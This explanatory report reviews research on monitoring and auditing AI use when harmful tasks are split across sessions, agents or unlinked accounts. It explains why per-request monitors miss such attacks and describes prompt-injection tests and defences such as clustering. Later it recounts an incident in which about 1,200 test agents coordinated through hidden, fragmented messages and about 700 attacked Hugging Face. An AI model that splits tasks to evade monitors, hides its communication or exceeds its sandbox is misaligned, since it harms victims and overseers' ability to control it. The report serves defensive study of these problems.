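What a monitor is asked to judge also determines which kinds of misuse it can catch. In a second set of tests, the harmful instruction came from a prompt injection instead of the user. The monitor that judged overall intention scored only 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the malicious text was in every session, including those where the agent ignored it. The monitor that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985. An auditor who wants to know whether the clerk or a hijacked agent was responsible should prefer a monitor that judges actions.

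If an agent gives each step to a different helper, a monitor that reads only one helper's session must again judge that step in isolation. Pramod and colleagues recommend monitoring the session of the agent that hands out the work, because that session contains every request. They did not test tasks spread over several sessions.

### A test of summaries on computer-using agents

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on nine AI models control of a computer in a sealed test environment and asked them to carry out 52 harmful tasks, such as turning off a firewall. Four other set-ups of Claude and GPT-4o models served as monitors. A monitor judged the agent's actions at each step, and a single flag counted as a detection.

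The monitors detected 77% of the harmful tasks on average when they could read the instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. They usually did worse with the actions alone. In one task, an agent copied pictures into an upload folder, which looked like a backup. The instruction said the copying was secret preparation for taking the pictures without permission. A monitor that read the instruction flagged the task, but one that saw only the commands did not.

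Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summarisation, following a method Anthropic had proposed earlier that year. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet to monitor an agent that also ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. Detection improved by up to 13%, with the larger gain for the newer monitor. There were only 52 tasks, so a gain of 13 percentage points would be about seven more detections.

This is encouraging but quite weak evidence for an auditor. The monitoring test included no harmless tasks, so it doesn't show how often monitors raise false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test also didn't cover split requests, because each task began with a single instruction that stated the goal.

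The models are also old by now. The closest later result is for the quote-picking monitor in Pramod and colleagues' tests, which also condenses the session before judging it. On Gemma 4, it had the best timing of the four monitors but caught no more tasks than plain rereading. On Qwen3.6, it caught fewer (86%, compared with 96%). It also saved no computation, because it picked its quotes from the whole conversation again at each step.

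### When every turn looks harmless

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues reported a much worse result. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open-weight models. In each conversation, they split a request that the model's safety training should make it refuse across the four turns. A monitor kept a running score using the CUSUM rule.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt succeeded | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
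| The attempt did not succeed | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |

The monitor caught 306 of the 2,526 successful attempts, a recall of 12.11%. Its false-alarm rate was 15.1%. Flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught about 349.

Mathematically, no other rule is guaranteed to detect a change faster than CUSUM in the worst case, over the long run and for a given rate of false alarms. This guarantee requires the running score's average change per turn, which statisticians call drift, to be negative in harmless conversations and positive once an attack begins. That assumption failed in these conversations. Each turn was polite and looked harmless, so there was almost nothing to add to the score.

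The monitor in this study added the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to a running total at each turn, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds, as in the earlier example of ten suspicious entries. A turn that is equally common in harmful and harmless conversations adds nothing to the total, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of conversation using such turns.

The poor result doesn't show that rereading fails, because Chen and colleagues never specified a running score, and Pratap and colleagues added the CUSUM rule themselves. A simple keyword search scored each turn in half of the conversations, and the published recall combines those with the half scored by an AI model. The "false alarms" apparently came from failed attempts at misuse, which many auditors would want to know about, and not from ordinary users.

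Even so, the gap between 93% and 12% needs explaining. Pratap and colleagues think the individual pieces in DecomposedHarm were more suspicious than the ones they used. The monitor that caught 78% of the DecomposedHarm tasks from single messages supports this explanation. A high detection rate on one collection of split tasks may therefore reflect how suspicious the pieces were more than how well the monitor combines them. Running a one-message monitor on the same tasks would show how much reading the whole session adds.

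### Monitoring long-running agents at OpenAI

An AI company may also want to monitor the whole sequence of its own agent's actions, even when the user means no harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Such a model has more opportunities to do something unwanted because it keeps trying. OpenAI paused access after it saw failures that its pre-release tests had not caught.

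Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures, improved the model's training for long tasks, gave users more visibility and control, and added "trajectory-level monitoring". A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes during a task, so this kind of monitor evaluates the steps together.

OpenAI's evidence is its own experience with the model, which is good reason to think that tests of short tasks can miss problems in long ones. It does not show how well the monitor works by itself, because OpenAI made several other changes at the same time. The failures also came from the agent, not from a user splitting up a task, although a monitor needs much the same joined record in both cases.

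### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones:

```
true alarms    90% of 10        = 9
false alarms   1% of 999,990    = about 10,000
```

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to check them all.

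| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 96% | 10% | 9.6 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 |

The second row uses the best detection rate on Gemma 4 from Pramod and colleagues' tests, with the 10% limit on false alarms. The higher detection rate catches less than one extra harmful session and comes with 90,000 more false alarms. For about half of the alarms to be real, the provider would need a false-alarm rate near 0.001%.

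Current monitors may be a long way from that. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, five of the six combinations of monitor and threat they examined on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. Too many harmless sessions had the highest possible score, so raising the threshold could not separate them from harmful ones.

A much larger share of alarms are true when an auditor already has a reason to look at a particular group. If 10 of the group's 1,000 sessions are harmful, the first monitor in the table gives 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones. For example, the monitor would be quite useful to a firm that knows its outing budget was overspent and can start with the people who organised outings.

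### Triage and human review

A provider can also reduce false alarms by triage: a monitor that uses little compute reads everything, and a more thorough one reads only what the first one flags. If the second monitor also catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a small team could read in a week.

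Two monitors often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a session as fraud when somebody is preparing a training course on fraud. If the second monitor dismisses only half of the false alarms, 5,000 remain. Using different kinds of monitor should help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koran and colleagues in which combining three different monitors brought 2.4 times as much improvement as combining three copies of one.

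Providers can also rank the alarms by score and have people read as many as they have time for. This doesn't work when thousands of harmless sessions share the top score with the harmful ones, because the order in which people read them is then arbitrary.

Unlike a monitor, human reviewers can ask the clerk what the coach was for, or compare the answer with the visitor book. But they need to see the whole session, because people who saw one page at a time in Zhou and colleagues' study noticed almost none of the harmful combinations. A reviewer who dismisses a thousand false alarms for each real one might also easily dismiss the real one.

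Human review also takes time, and the provider has to decide what to do with flagged sessions in the meantime. Blocking them all would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions to stop 9 harmful ones. For most alarms, it would be more reasonable to let the session continue and exempt its log entries from routine deletion until someone has reviewed them.

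## What if the calls come from accounts that cannot be linked?

Monitoring whole sessions requires a way to identify which calls belong together. Suppose the clerk and two colleagues each use a personal account with the same AI provider to arrange one part of the outing, then save the three confirmations in a shared folder. The provider's records show three customers with different names and payment cards, each making one ordinary booking.

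### Visible groups and access coalitions

A provider can group calls by account, payment card, network address or timing. The visible groups that result may not match the access coalitions, which Sun and colleagues define by who can combine the answers. In this diagram, the accounts are on the left and the places where the answers end up are on the right:

```
account 1   coach     ----+
account 2   room      ----+---->  the outing folder
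account 3   lunch     ----+

account 4   parking   --------->  a salesperson
            printer   --------->  the office manager
```

The first three accounts belong to one coalition, and two people share account 4. An auditor who grouped calls only by account would miss the outing and might suspect a plan connecting the parking space and the printer.

With better linking rules, the groups a provider can see match the coalitions more closely. For example, if the clerk and both colleagues had paid with the firm's card, the provider could have put all three bookings in one group. The problem is harder when none of the provider's records connect the accounts.

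### Two worlds with the same log

Sun and colleagues prove that in this case the provider's log can't show whether anyone combined the answers. The argument has four premises:

1. The task needs several answers, and no single account receives enough of them to complete it.
2. Nothing else in the traffic supplies the missing pieces.
3. People combine the answers outside the service, so combining them creates no log entry.
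4. The service decides whether to answer each request using only what it has seen so far, perhaps with some random choice of its own.

Now compare two worlds:

```
                      World 1              World 2
account 1 asks for    a coach              a coach
account 2 asks for    a room               a room
account 3 asks for    a lunch              a lunch
the answers go to     one shared folder    three strangers
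```

The first request is the same in both worlds, so the service makes the same decision about it, assuming any random choices also come out the same. Each later request then follows an identical history and gets the same decision, so the two logs match entry for entry. If the service answered all three requests, only World 1 contains someone with everything needed for the outing.

More analysis of the same requests doesn't help. The proof also covers anything the service computes from the data it has received, including the model's draft answers, summaries and suspicion scores, because each computation has the same inputs in both worlds. Even a perfect understanding of every request wouldn't reveal who shares a folder. The proof doesn't cover independent evidence, such as an identity check or a record of what somebody later did with an answer.

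### Does hindsight help an auditor?

The complete log would be the same whether the three account holders worked together or had never met. An auditor therefore can't learn from it who combined the answers, even with far more time than a monitor, which must decide before each answer goes out.

One world may still be more likely than the other. If three accounts opened within a minute of each other and all asked about forty people on 9 October, an auditor who had seen similar cases would have good reason to suspect a connection. Sun and colleagues accept that such patterns can reveal a coalition. But the auditor's knowledge of earlier cases is evidence from outside the log, and it is better grounds for suspicion than for an accusation.

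The main advantage of working after the event is that the auditor can look outside the log. The auditor can ask who paid, who turned up on 9 October, and where the confirmations are. Once somebody finds the shared folder, the log becomes useful again, because the auditor can use it to confirm which account received each document in the folder and when.

### How many harmless requests must a service refuse?

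A provider that can't tell who combines the answers could still stop a harmful task by refusing one of its pieces. But it would also have to refuse people who want the same functionality for a harmless purpose. Sun and colleagues call these harmless requests "matched controls".

Suppose the provider wants to stop the over-budget outing. In one week it receives 10 requests for a coach, 5 for a room and 20 for a lunch, and one of each belongs to the outing. There are 10 × 5 × 20, or 1,000, ways to pick one of each. Every combination includes a room, so the provider can stop the outing by refusing all five room requests, which also turns away four harmless customers. Refusing all the coach requests would turn away 9 and refusing all the lunch requests 19, so refusing the rooms turns away the fewest.

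The provider could also toss a coin once and refuse all five room requests only if it lands heads. It would then turn away two harmless customers on average, and the outing would go ahead half the time. No rule can do better, because the outing's room request looks just like the other four, so any rule that refuses it half the time must also refuse each of the others half the time.

For any number of tasks, the general result is:

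```
lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)
```

B is the number of matched harmless requests that the service expects to refuse during one attack campaign. Each task the service wants to stop has a smallest count, which is the number of matched harmless requests for the piece that has the fewest. D is the sum of these smallest counts over all such tasks. The outing is one task with a smallest count of 4, so D is 4. With the coin toss, B is 2 and the lowest attack success is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. When there are several tasks, "attack success" means the chance of success for the task most likely to succeed.

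The formula assumes that the attacker follows a fixed plan and tries each piece only once, that attack requests are interchangeable with the matched harmless ones, and that no request counts towards two pieces. It also assumes that the defender sees every account and knows exactly what each request is for, so real monitors should do worse.

Sun and colleagues apply the formula to their collection of 91 tasks, which together need 365 pieces of functionality. If each piece has exactly one matched harmless request, the smallest count for every task is 1, so D is 91. To reduce attack success to zero, the service must then refuse 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%. The researchers collected 11,393 matched harmless requests, between 10 and 53 for each piece. With these, D is 1,998, and the service must refuse 17.54% of the harmless requests. The share is lower because the service can choose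 the piece of each task with the fewest matched harmless requests.

| Matched harmless requests | D | Share refused for zero attack success | Lowest attack success if the service refuses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 (one per piece) | 91 | 24.93% | 96.0% |
| 11,393 (10 to 53 per piece) | 1,998 | 17.54% | 94.3% |

The last column follows from the formula. A bigger service has no advantage here, because if every count doubles, D doubles too and the percentages stay the same.

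These are percentages of the people who want the protected functions, who may be a tiny share of a service's customers. In one of the paper's simulations, these people sent 0.061% of the harmless traffic, so a policy that refused a quarter of their requests turned away about 1 in 6,500 of all harmless requests. A provider might well accept that for a few very dangerous functions. Sun and colleagues warn that the overall figure can understate the burden of such a policy, and it would not help a security engineer whose work depends on one of those functions.

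### When the harmless users are regulars

Suppose one events company makes all the harmless room bookings from an account the provider has known for years, while the outing's request comes from a new account. The provider can delay the first room request from any new account without delaying the company's requests. It can now use the age of the account to tell the outing's request from the harmless ones, which it could not do from the text of the requests.

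In the most favourable case that Sun and colleagues analyse, the harmless users of each function form one stable, recognisable group. The service chooses one piece of each task and blocks the first request for it from every group it hasn't seen before. Attack success falls to zero, and the service refuses only about 0.80% of harmless requests, or one per task. When every harmless user is also a newcomer, the service has to refuse 17.54% of harmless requests to get the same protection.

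Most services would fall in between. Across 800 simulated ways of dividing harmless users into groups, a rule that blocked newcomers and refused 1% of harmless requests left a median attack success rate of 80%, with the middle 90% of results ranging from 36% to 91%. All these figures assume a single attempt, and the favourable case disappears when attackers can try repeatedly.

### A test of ten policies

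Sun and colleagues also tested working monitors on their tasks. Each task was a programming job that AI models refused as a whole but would complete in separate parts. Automated tests confirmed that the parts and the assembled program worked. The researchers added the matched harmless requests and a large sample of ordinary requests from a bank of 1.5 million. A policy could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

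Of the ten policies, one did nothing and eight were monitors that a provider could run. The tenth received a list of which function each request was for, which no real provider would have. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks, and the researchers used others to prepare the defences. They then tried 23 further tasks from families they had not used to prepare any defence. The table shows results for five of the policies when the attacker made one attempt.

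| Policy | Main test: attack success | Main test: matched harmless requests blocked | New tasks: attack success | New tasks: matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Scores only the current request for harm | 100% | 0 | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Judges a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Compares requests with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
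| Keeps an exact ledger across all accounts | 0 | 22.3% | 0 | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within both limits stopped many attacks. The best one left attack success at 97.6% in the main test and 99.0% on the new tasks. The policy that judged summaries looks very effective on the new tasks, but it blocked almost two-thirds of the harmless people who wanted the same functions.

The exact ledger in the last row is an ideal version of the running list of bookings described earlier. It stopped every attack, but only by treating all customers as one person, so it also blocked harmless customers whose requests happened to complete a set. Keeping a separate exact ledger for each visible group blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attacks, because each piece came from a new account. A reference policy with information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking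 any harmless customers.

Five of eight monitoring methods scored 0.97 to 0.99 at telling requests for protected functions from ordinary traffic, where 0.5 is guessing. Several could also tell attack requests from matched harmless ones at first, but only because the researchers' software had put an opening passage in every harmless request. With that passage deleted, the scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

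The eight working monitors were weaker than a large provider's might be. Four used a small model that read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the harmless requests those characters contained background, not the question. Better monitors would probably improve on some rows of the table, but they could not identify what each request was for more accurately than the exact ledger did, and the ledger still failed to meet the limits.

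### Where the assumptions may fail

All the tasks were synthetic programming jobs that ran in a sealed test environment. Programming suits this kind of study because software can check whether the pieces work together. Programming may also be easier than other work to split into ordinary-looking parts. A fraud that needs a forged invoice, for instance, may include at least one request that few honest people would make.

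Attacks are much harder to stop when many honest people want each piece. When Sun and colleagues kept only one matched harmless request for each attack request on the new tasks, the policy that judged summaries cut attack success to 39.8% and stayed within both limits. With about 11.6 harmless requests for each attack request, no policy within the limits cut attack success below 99.4%. A provider therefore has a better chance of protecting functions that few honest people use.

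The assumption that requests are interchangeable is the one most likely to fail in real cases. Sun and colleagues enforced it by varying which requests counted as the attack, but real people may leave clues, as the GTG-1002 group did when it had Claude write up stolen credentials. Nobody has measured how often real split tasks contain such clues, and Sun and colleagues don't claim to estimate it.

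The theorem is also deliberately limited to an auditor who has only the service's own record of requests and accounts. A provider may have outside evidence, such as police requests, complaints from victims, or records from tools it runs itself, and any of these could distinguish World 1 from World 2.

### Linking accounts by what they ask for

Two other papers report much better results without relying on account names. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group similar requests from different accounts as they arrive:

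1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The request joins the cluster of earlier requests that it most resembles, or starts a new one.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has built up enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

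The fourth step rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The researchers tested the system on difficult security exercises that an AI agent had divided among helpers in separate accounts, and mixed these with harmless coding and web sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
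|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clusters help, but the monitor caught more than half of the attacks without them, so many of the pieces must have looked suspicious on their own. False alarms are also a problem. In one of the paper's examples, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 harmless ones, and at a false alarm rate of 1.47% the system would refuse about 400 of the harmless ones. In a real service, harmful conversations would be much rarer than one in a hundred. Brown and colleagues note that the advantage of using clusters narrows as harmless traffic grows, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

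Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, go further and assume that the service has no reliable account data. They trained one text encoder on thousands of harmful goals, each divided into pieces, so that pieces of the same goal get similar embeddings even if they are about different subjects. The system blocks a request if its embedding is close enough to that of an earlier request. A second encoder, without this training, detects near-repeats of earlier requests so that the system can reuse its earlier decisions, which reduces false alarms.

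In tests on goals that were not in the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks and fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a stricter test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the user had already received one or two answers. The system also has to store other people's requests, and one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory holds about 6 million, roughly an hour of traffic at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests a second. In tests, it still worked well when it kept a quarter as many entries as there had been requests, but bookings on three different days would need far more storage.

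These results don't contradict the theorem, because neither test was designed to include many honest people who wanted exactly the same pieces as the attacker. When Sun and colleagues adapted both systems to their own tasks, neither blocked anything at the chosen settings, and attack success stayed at 100%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to both systems, because the clustering system's model read only 400 characters and TwinGate's released settings cover only the first 64 tokens of each request. A repaired version of TwinGate read more of the text but still had no useful setting within the limits.

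Clustering requests by content is therefore worth trying when a task has pieces that few honest people need. An auditor should treat a cluster as a lead, because it shows that several requests would fit together but not whether the same party received the answers.

### Verified identity

If a provider checks customers' identities, it can link three accounts that belong to one person. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give some idea of how much this helps. They assume that the provider can trace every request to one user, and they have a model read up to 30 of that user's most suspicious prompts from all sessions together. With Meta's Llama-3-70B, this raised the score for detecting misuse from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is again guessing. With a smaller model trained for the purpose, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Precision fell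 when harmful prompts were a small part of what a user sent, so a busy account can be hard to judge even when the provider knows whose it is.

An identity check also wouldn't reveal that the clerk and the two colleagues were working together, since all three are real people with genuine documents. It would give an auditor the names of three people to question, but if somebody had stolen one of the accounts, one of those names would be wrong.

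The provider may not need to know users' names itself. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) analyses a design for a national identity system for AI agents in China. Each agent has a stable public identifier, while one government agency holds people's identities and another holds the links to their agents. Businesses see only the identifier, and anyone who wants the name behind it needs a separate legal order for each agency. An auditor could use the identifier to join one agent's calls to many services. But if a person ran three agents, the businesses' records would presumably contain three identifiers, and joining them would again depend on the agencies.

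### The bank rule on adding up cash

US banks have long had a similar problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer can try to avoid a report by dividing a large sum into smaller ones. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in or out in a business day and the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person".

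If somebody deposits $4,000 at each of three branches, the bank must add up the deposits once it knows that they belong to one person. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, says this applies across all of a bank's domestic branches. The bank's report must include the details used to check the customer's identity, such as a driving licence number, and not just the words "known customer".

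The phrase "on behalf of" extends the rule from visible groups to something like access coalitions. If three friends each deposit $4,000 for a fourth person, the bank must add up the deposits only if it knows they are for the same person. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, said in a ruling that whether separate transactions are on one person's behalf "depends upon all of the facts and circumstances involved". In other guidance, FinCEN describes a man who owned three businesses with separate tax numbers and accounts, and regularly used money from one account to pay the other businesses' expenses. A bank could not have learned this from the deposits alone.

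The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also forbids structuring transactions to evade these reports. An AI provider could put a similar ban in its terms of use, which would give it grounds to act against someone who admitted to splitting a task. The provider would still need evidence of who was involved and why. Combining transactions is also easier for a bank, which can add up the dollar amounts, whereas an AI provider must first decide which answers would be dangerous together.

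### A cost for new accounts

A provider can also discourage people from opening many accounts by requiring a deposit or a waiting period for each one, or by setting a low limit on early use. If the deposit is £50, the clerk and the two colleagues must pay £150 between them, while an ordinary customer pays £50. This would deter someone who wanted to save a few pounds on a lunch, but it would hardly affect a state-sponsored espionage group. It would also turn away some honest students and small firms.

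Such costs may be more useful for limiting repeated attempts. A service with many recognisable regular customers can easily defend itself against a single attempt, and that advantage could last longer if each further attempt required another deposit. Sun and colleagues mention payment, reputation and rate limits as possible defences but did not test any of them, so nobody yet knows how high the cost would have to be.

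### Control over how people use the answers

The firm could stop the overspend without knowing who was cooperating. If every supplier had to charge the outing to one budget code with a £500 limit, the payment system would decline the last booking, no matter which accounts had asked for the quotes. An auditor could also see the total in a single payment record.

Sun and colleagues list several controls of this kind, including narrower permissions, restricted tools and sealed environments for running code. They did not test these either, but the controls avoid the problem in their proof because the pieces come together in a place where somebody can see them. This works only when the actor needs that place to finish the task. A payment has to go through the firm's accounts, for example, but anyone can copy three paragraphs of text into a document on their own computer.

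## How can one test whether an audit trail would reveal a split task?

A firm can test whether its logs would reveal a split task by running some harmless split tasks and asking an auditor to find them. One employee plans the tasks and lists every call. The auditor gets only the stored logs and tries to work out which calls belonged together, and the firm compares the answer with the list. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI applications need audit logs that support forensic analysis after an incident, and this test would show whether a firm's logs do.

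### Planting the jobs

The test could work like this:

1. A planner writes several ordinary office jobs, such as an outing, a leaving party, a training day and a stationery order.
2. Staff carry them out during normal work and spread the calls over several chats, days and tools. For some jobs, they also use several accounts.
3. The planner keeps an answer key, separate from the logs, that gives each call's job, its place in the order and its principal.
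4. The firm waits for as long as a real investigation would usually take to begin.
5. The auditor receives the stored logs, but not the number of jobs or their dates.
6. The auditor divides the calls into jobs, puts each job in order and names the principals. "Don't know" is an acceptable answer.

The prompts shouldn't contain a label such as "test job 3", because the auditor could then find the whole job with one search. At least two jobs should resemble each other, so that the auditor can't succeed just by grouping calls on the same subject. The wait before the audit matters because logs expire. If a provider deletes text after 30 days and the firm's investigations usually begin after six weeks, an audit the morning after the jobs ran would give the auditor text that a real investigation would lack.

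Other users' calls stay in the logs too. The planner doesn't know which of those belong together, but does know that none of them is part of a planted job, so if the auditor adds a stranger's taxi booking to the outing, the planner can count that as a mistake.

Doing one job in a single chat is also useful, because if an auditor can't reconstruct that job, splitting didn't cause the problem. The firm can then remove one field, such as the trace identifier, from the same logs and give them to a second auditor to see how much that field helps.

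### What to measure

Two calls from the same job form a true pair. Pairs let a tester score the auditor's answer even when the auditor's groups don't match the real jobs one for one.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of calls recorded | Planted calls with at least one log entry, divided by all planted calls |
| Linkage recall | True pairs that the auditor found, divided by all true pairs |
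| Linkage precision | True pairs that the auditor found, divided by all pairs the auditor proposed |
| Correct order | Found pairs that the auditor put in the right order, divided by all found true pairs |
| Correct principal | Calls for which the auditor named the right principal, divided by all planted calls |
| Time to reconstruct | Time from the request for the logs to the finished answer |

The order of calls matters when, for example, the auditor has to establish whether the clerk saw the total before confirming the lunch. An auditor who swaps those two calls in a job of five, where they are neighbours, still has 9 of the 10 pairs in the right order, and so could score 90% and still get this wrong.

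When scoring answers about principals, the firm should count wrong names separately from "don't know", because a wrong name can get an innocent person into trouble. It should also measure the days spent waiting for records separately from the hours spent reading them, because a three-week wait for a supplier's log needs a different remedy from a log that nobody can understand.

### A worked example

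Suppose the firm plants four jobs of five calls each: an outing, a leaving party, a training day and a stationery order. Each job has 5 × 4 / 2, or 10, pairs of calls, so there are 40 true pairs. The auditor splits the outing into a group of three calls and a group of two. The auditor also merges the leaving party with the training day, which were arranged by different receptionists who share a login. The auditor groups the stationery order's calls correctly.

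| Job | Pairs proposed | True pairs found | False pairs | True pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outing, in two groups | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Leaving party and training day, merged | 45 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Stationery order | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 34 | 25 | 6 |

```
recall     34 / 40 = 85%
precision  34 / 59 = 58%
```

Suppose the firm allows £500 per event. The auditor's first outing group contains a calendar check, the coach and the room, which together cost £410. The second contains the £160 lunch and an email to staff. Neither group exceeds the limit, so the auditor misses the overspend despite a recall of 85%.

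The merged group causes the opposite error. If the leaving party cost £280 and the training day £340, both were within the limit, but the auditor would report a single £620 event. Each receptionist would have to explain spending she had nothing to do with. In a fraud investigation, the same mistake could make somebody who asked one innocent question look like an accomplice.

Either measure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. An auditor who put all 20 calls into one group would have 100% recall, but only 21% of the 190 proposed pairs would be true. Recall matters more when the auditor is looking for leads, and precision matters more before anyone is accused. The firm should also count the jobs for which the auditor reached the right conclusion about the limit, which here was only one of the four.

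If the application failed to record one call from the stationery order, the auditor could find only 6 of that job's 10 pairs, and recall would fall to 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the firm counted only pairs for which both entries existed, recall would be 30 out of 36, or 83%. The first figure tests the whole audit trail, while the second is closer to a test of the auditor.

Long jobs also account for most of the pairs, since a job of 50 calls has 1,225. A firm that plants jobs of different lengths should therefore calculate recall for each job and average the results. It also needs more than four jobs, because even if an auditor reconstructed 20 out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

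### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, investigators had to solve a much larger version of this problem without knowing the correct answer beforehand. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

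METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote the report jointly. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time, and Hugging Face, the victim, published accounts of what it saw.

Some agents acted as coordinators and gave others separate parts of the attack. But the reasons Wijk and colleagues quote are about sharing research and avoiding duplicate effort, so the division of work isn't evidence that the agents wanted each log entry to look harmless. The case is useful here because investigators had to join a great many separate records, whatever the agents' reasons for creating them.

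| Investigators | Main records |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from a code sandbox that the agents used, and its own platform logs |
| Wijk and colleagues | A copy of the main message board, with 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their written reasoning |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, storage preserved from the shared software store, and files from an outside account that the agents used |

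According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It matched the sandbox logs to commands and then to its platform logs. Many of the agents' instructions were in encrypted pieces, and Hugging Face used an open-weight AI model to decipher most of them.

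### From fragments to agents

About 87% of the entries on the message board were fragments of files and meant nothing by themselves. The agents had posted the files in hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues used the numbering in the entries to put the pieces in order, and identified 5,855 files. They could decode 4,489 of them, or 77%.

They then had to find out which agent wrote each message. The agents had chosen their own names on the board, and anyone could post under any name. One agent admitted impersonating another by accident. On 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages, but Wijk and colleagues found only 429 signed messages by the end of that day, less than 1% of the total. Matching signatures showed only that the same key had signed both messages, since nothing tied the key to a particular run.

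The transcripts were better evidence, because they contained the tool calls that had posted the messages. To test how complete their collection was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the call that wrote each one. It found the exact call for 93. For nearly all the others, it found the agent but not the call, often because the transcript ended too early or had lost some activity when the agent's computer environment reset. It couldn't trace one message to any agent. (The rows of the report's table add up to 101, so one of the smaller categories is probably too high by one.)

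Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity. The first figure may be slightly high, because with one failure in a sample of 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

### Why the first collection was too small

An earlier version of this check had a much worse result. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Wijk and colleagues again sampled 100 messages, of which 15 were about the attack. They found the writers of only 3 of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and found 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

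For the later collection, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board between 7 and 13 July. This returned 1,196 transcripts and nearly all of the missing writers. Like per-event review, selecting records because they look suspicious leaves out people and agents whose own part looked ordinary. Selecting everyone who used the same board, file or folder worked far better here.

The two searches of the same 15 messages also show that an auditor can miss evidence that is in the records. At least six writers were in the records, and the first search found half of them. A firm that tests its own audit trail should have a second person repeat part of the search, or it may blame its logs for something the auditor overlooked.

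### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example because it had asked the computer for the date. They estimated the times of the actions in between by counting steps.

The method was tested about 139,000 times by hiding one known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours out. The known times tended to be close together, which made the test easier than estimating times in a long gap. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

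A 12-second error matters little when reconstructing an attack that lasted several days, but it would be too large for the clerk's invoice job, in which all five calls occurred within about five seconds.

### Finding out whose agents they were

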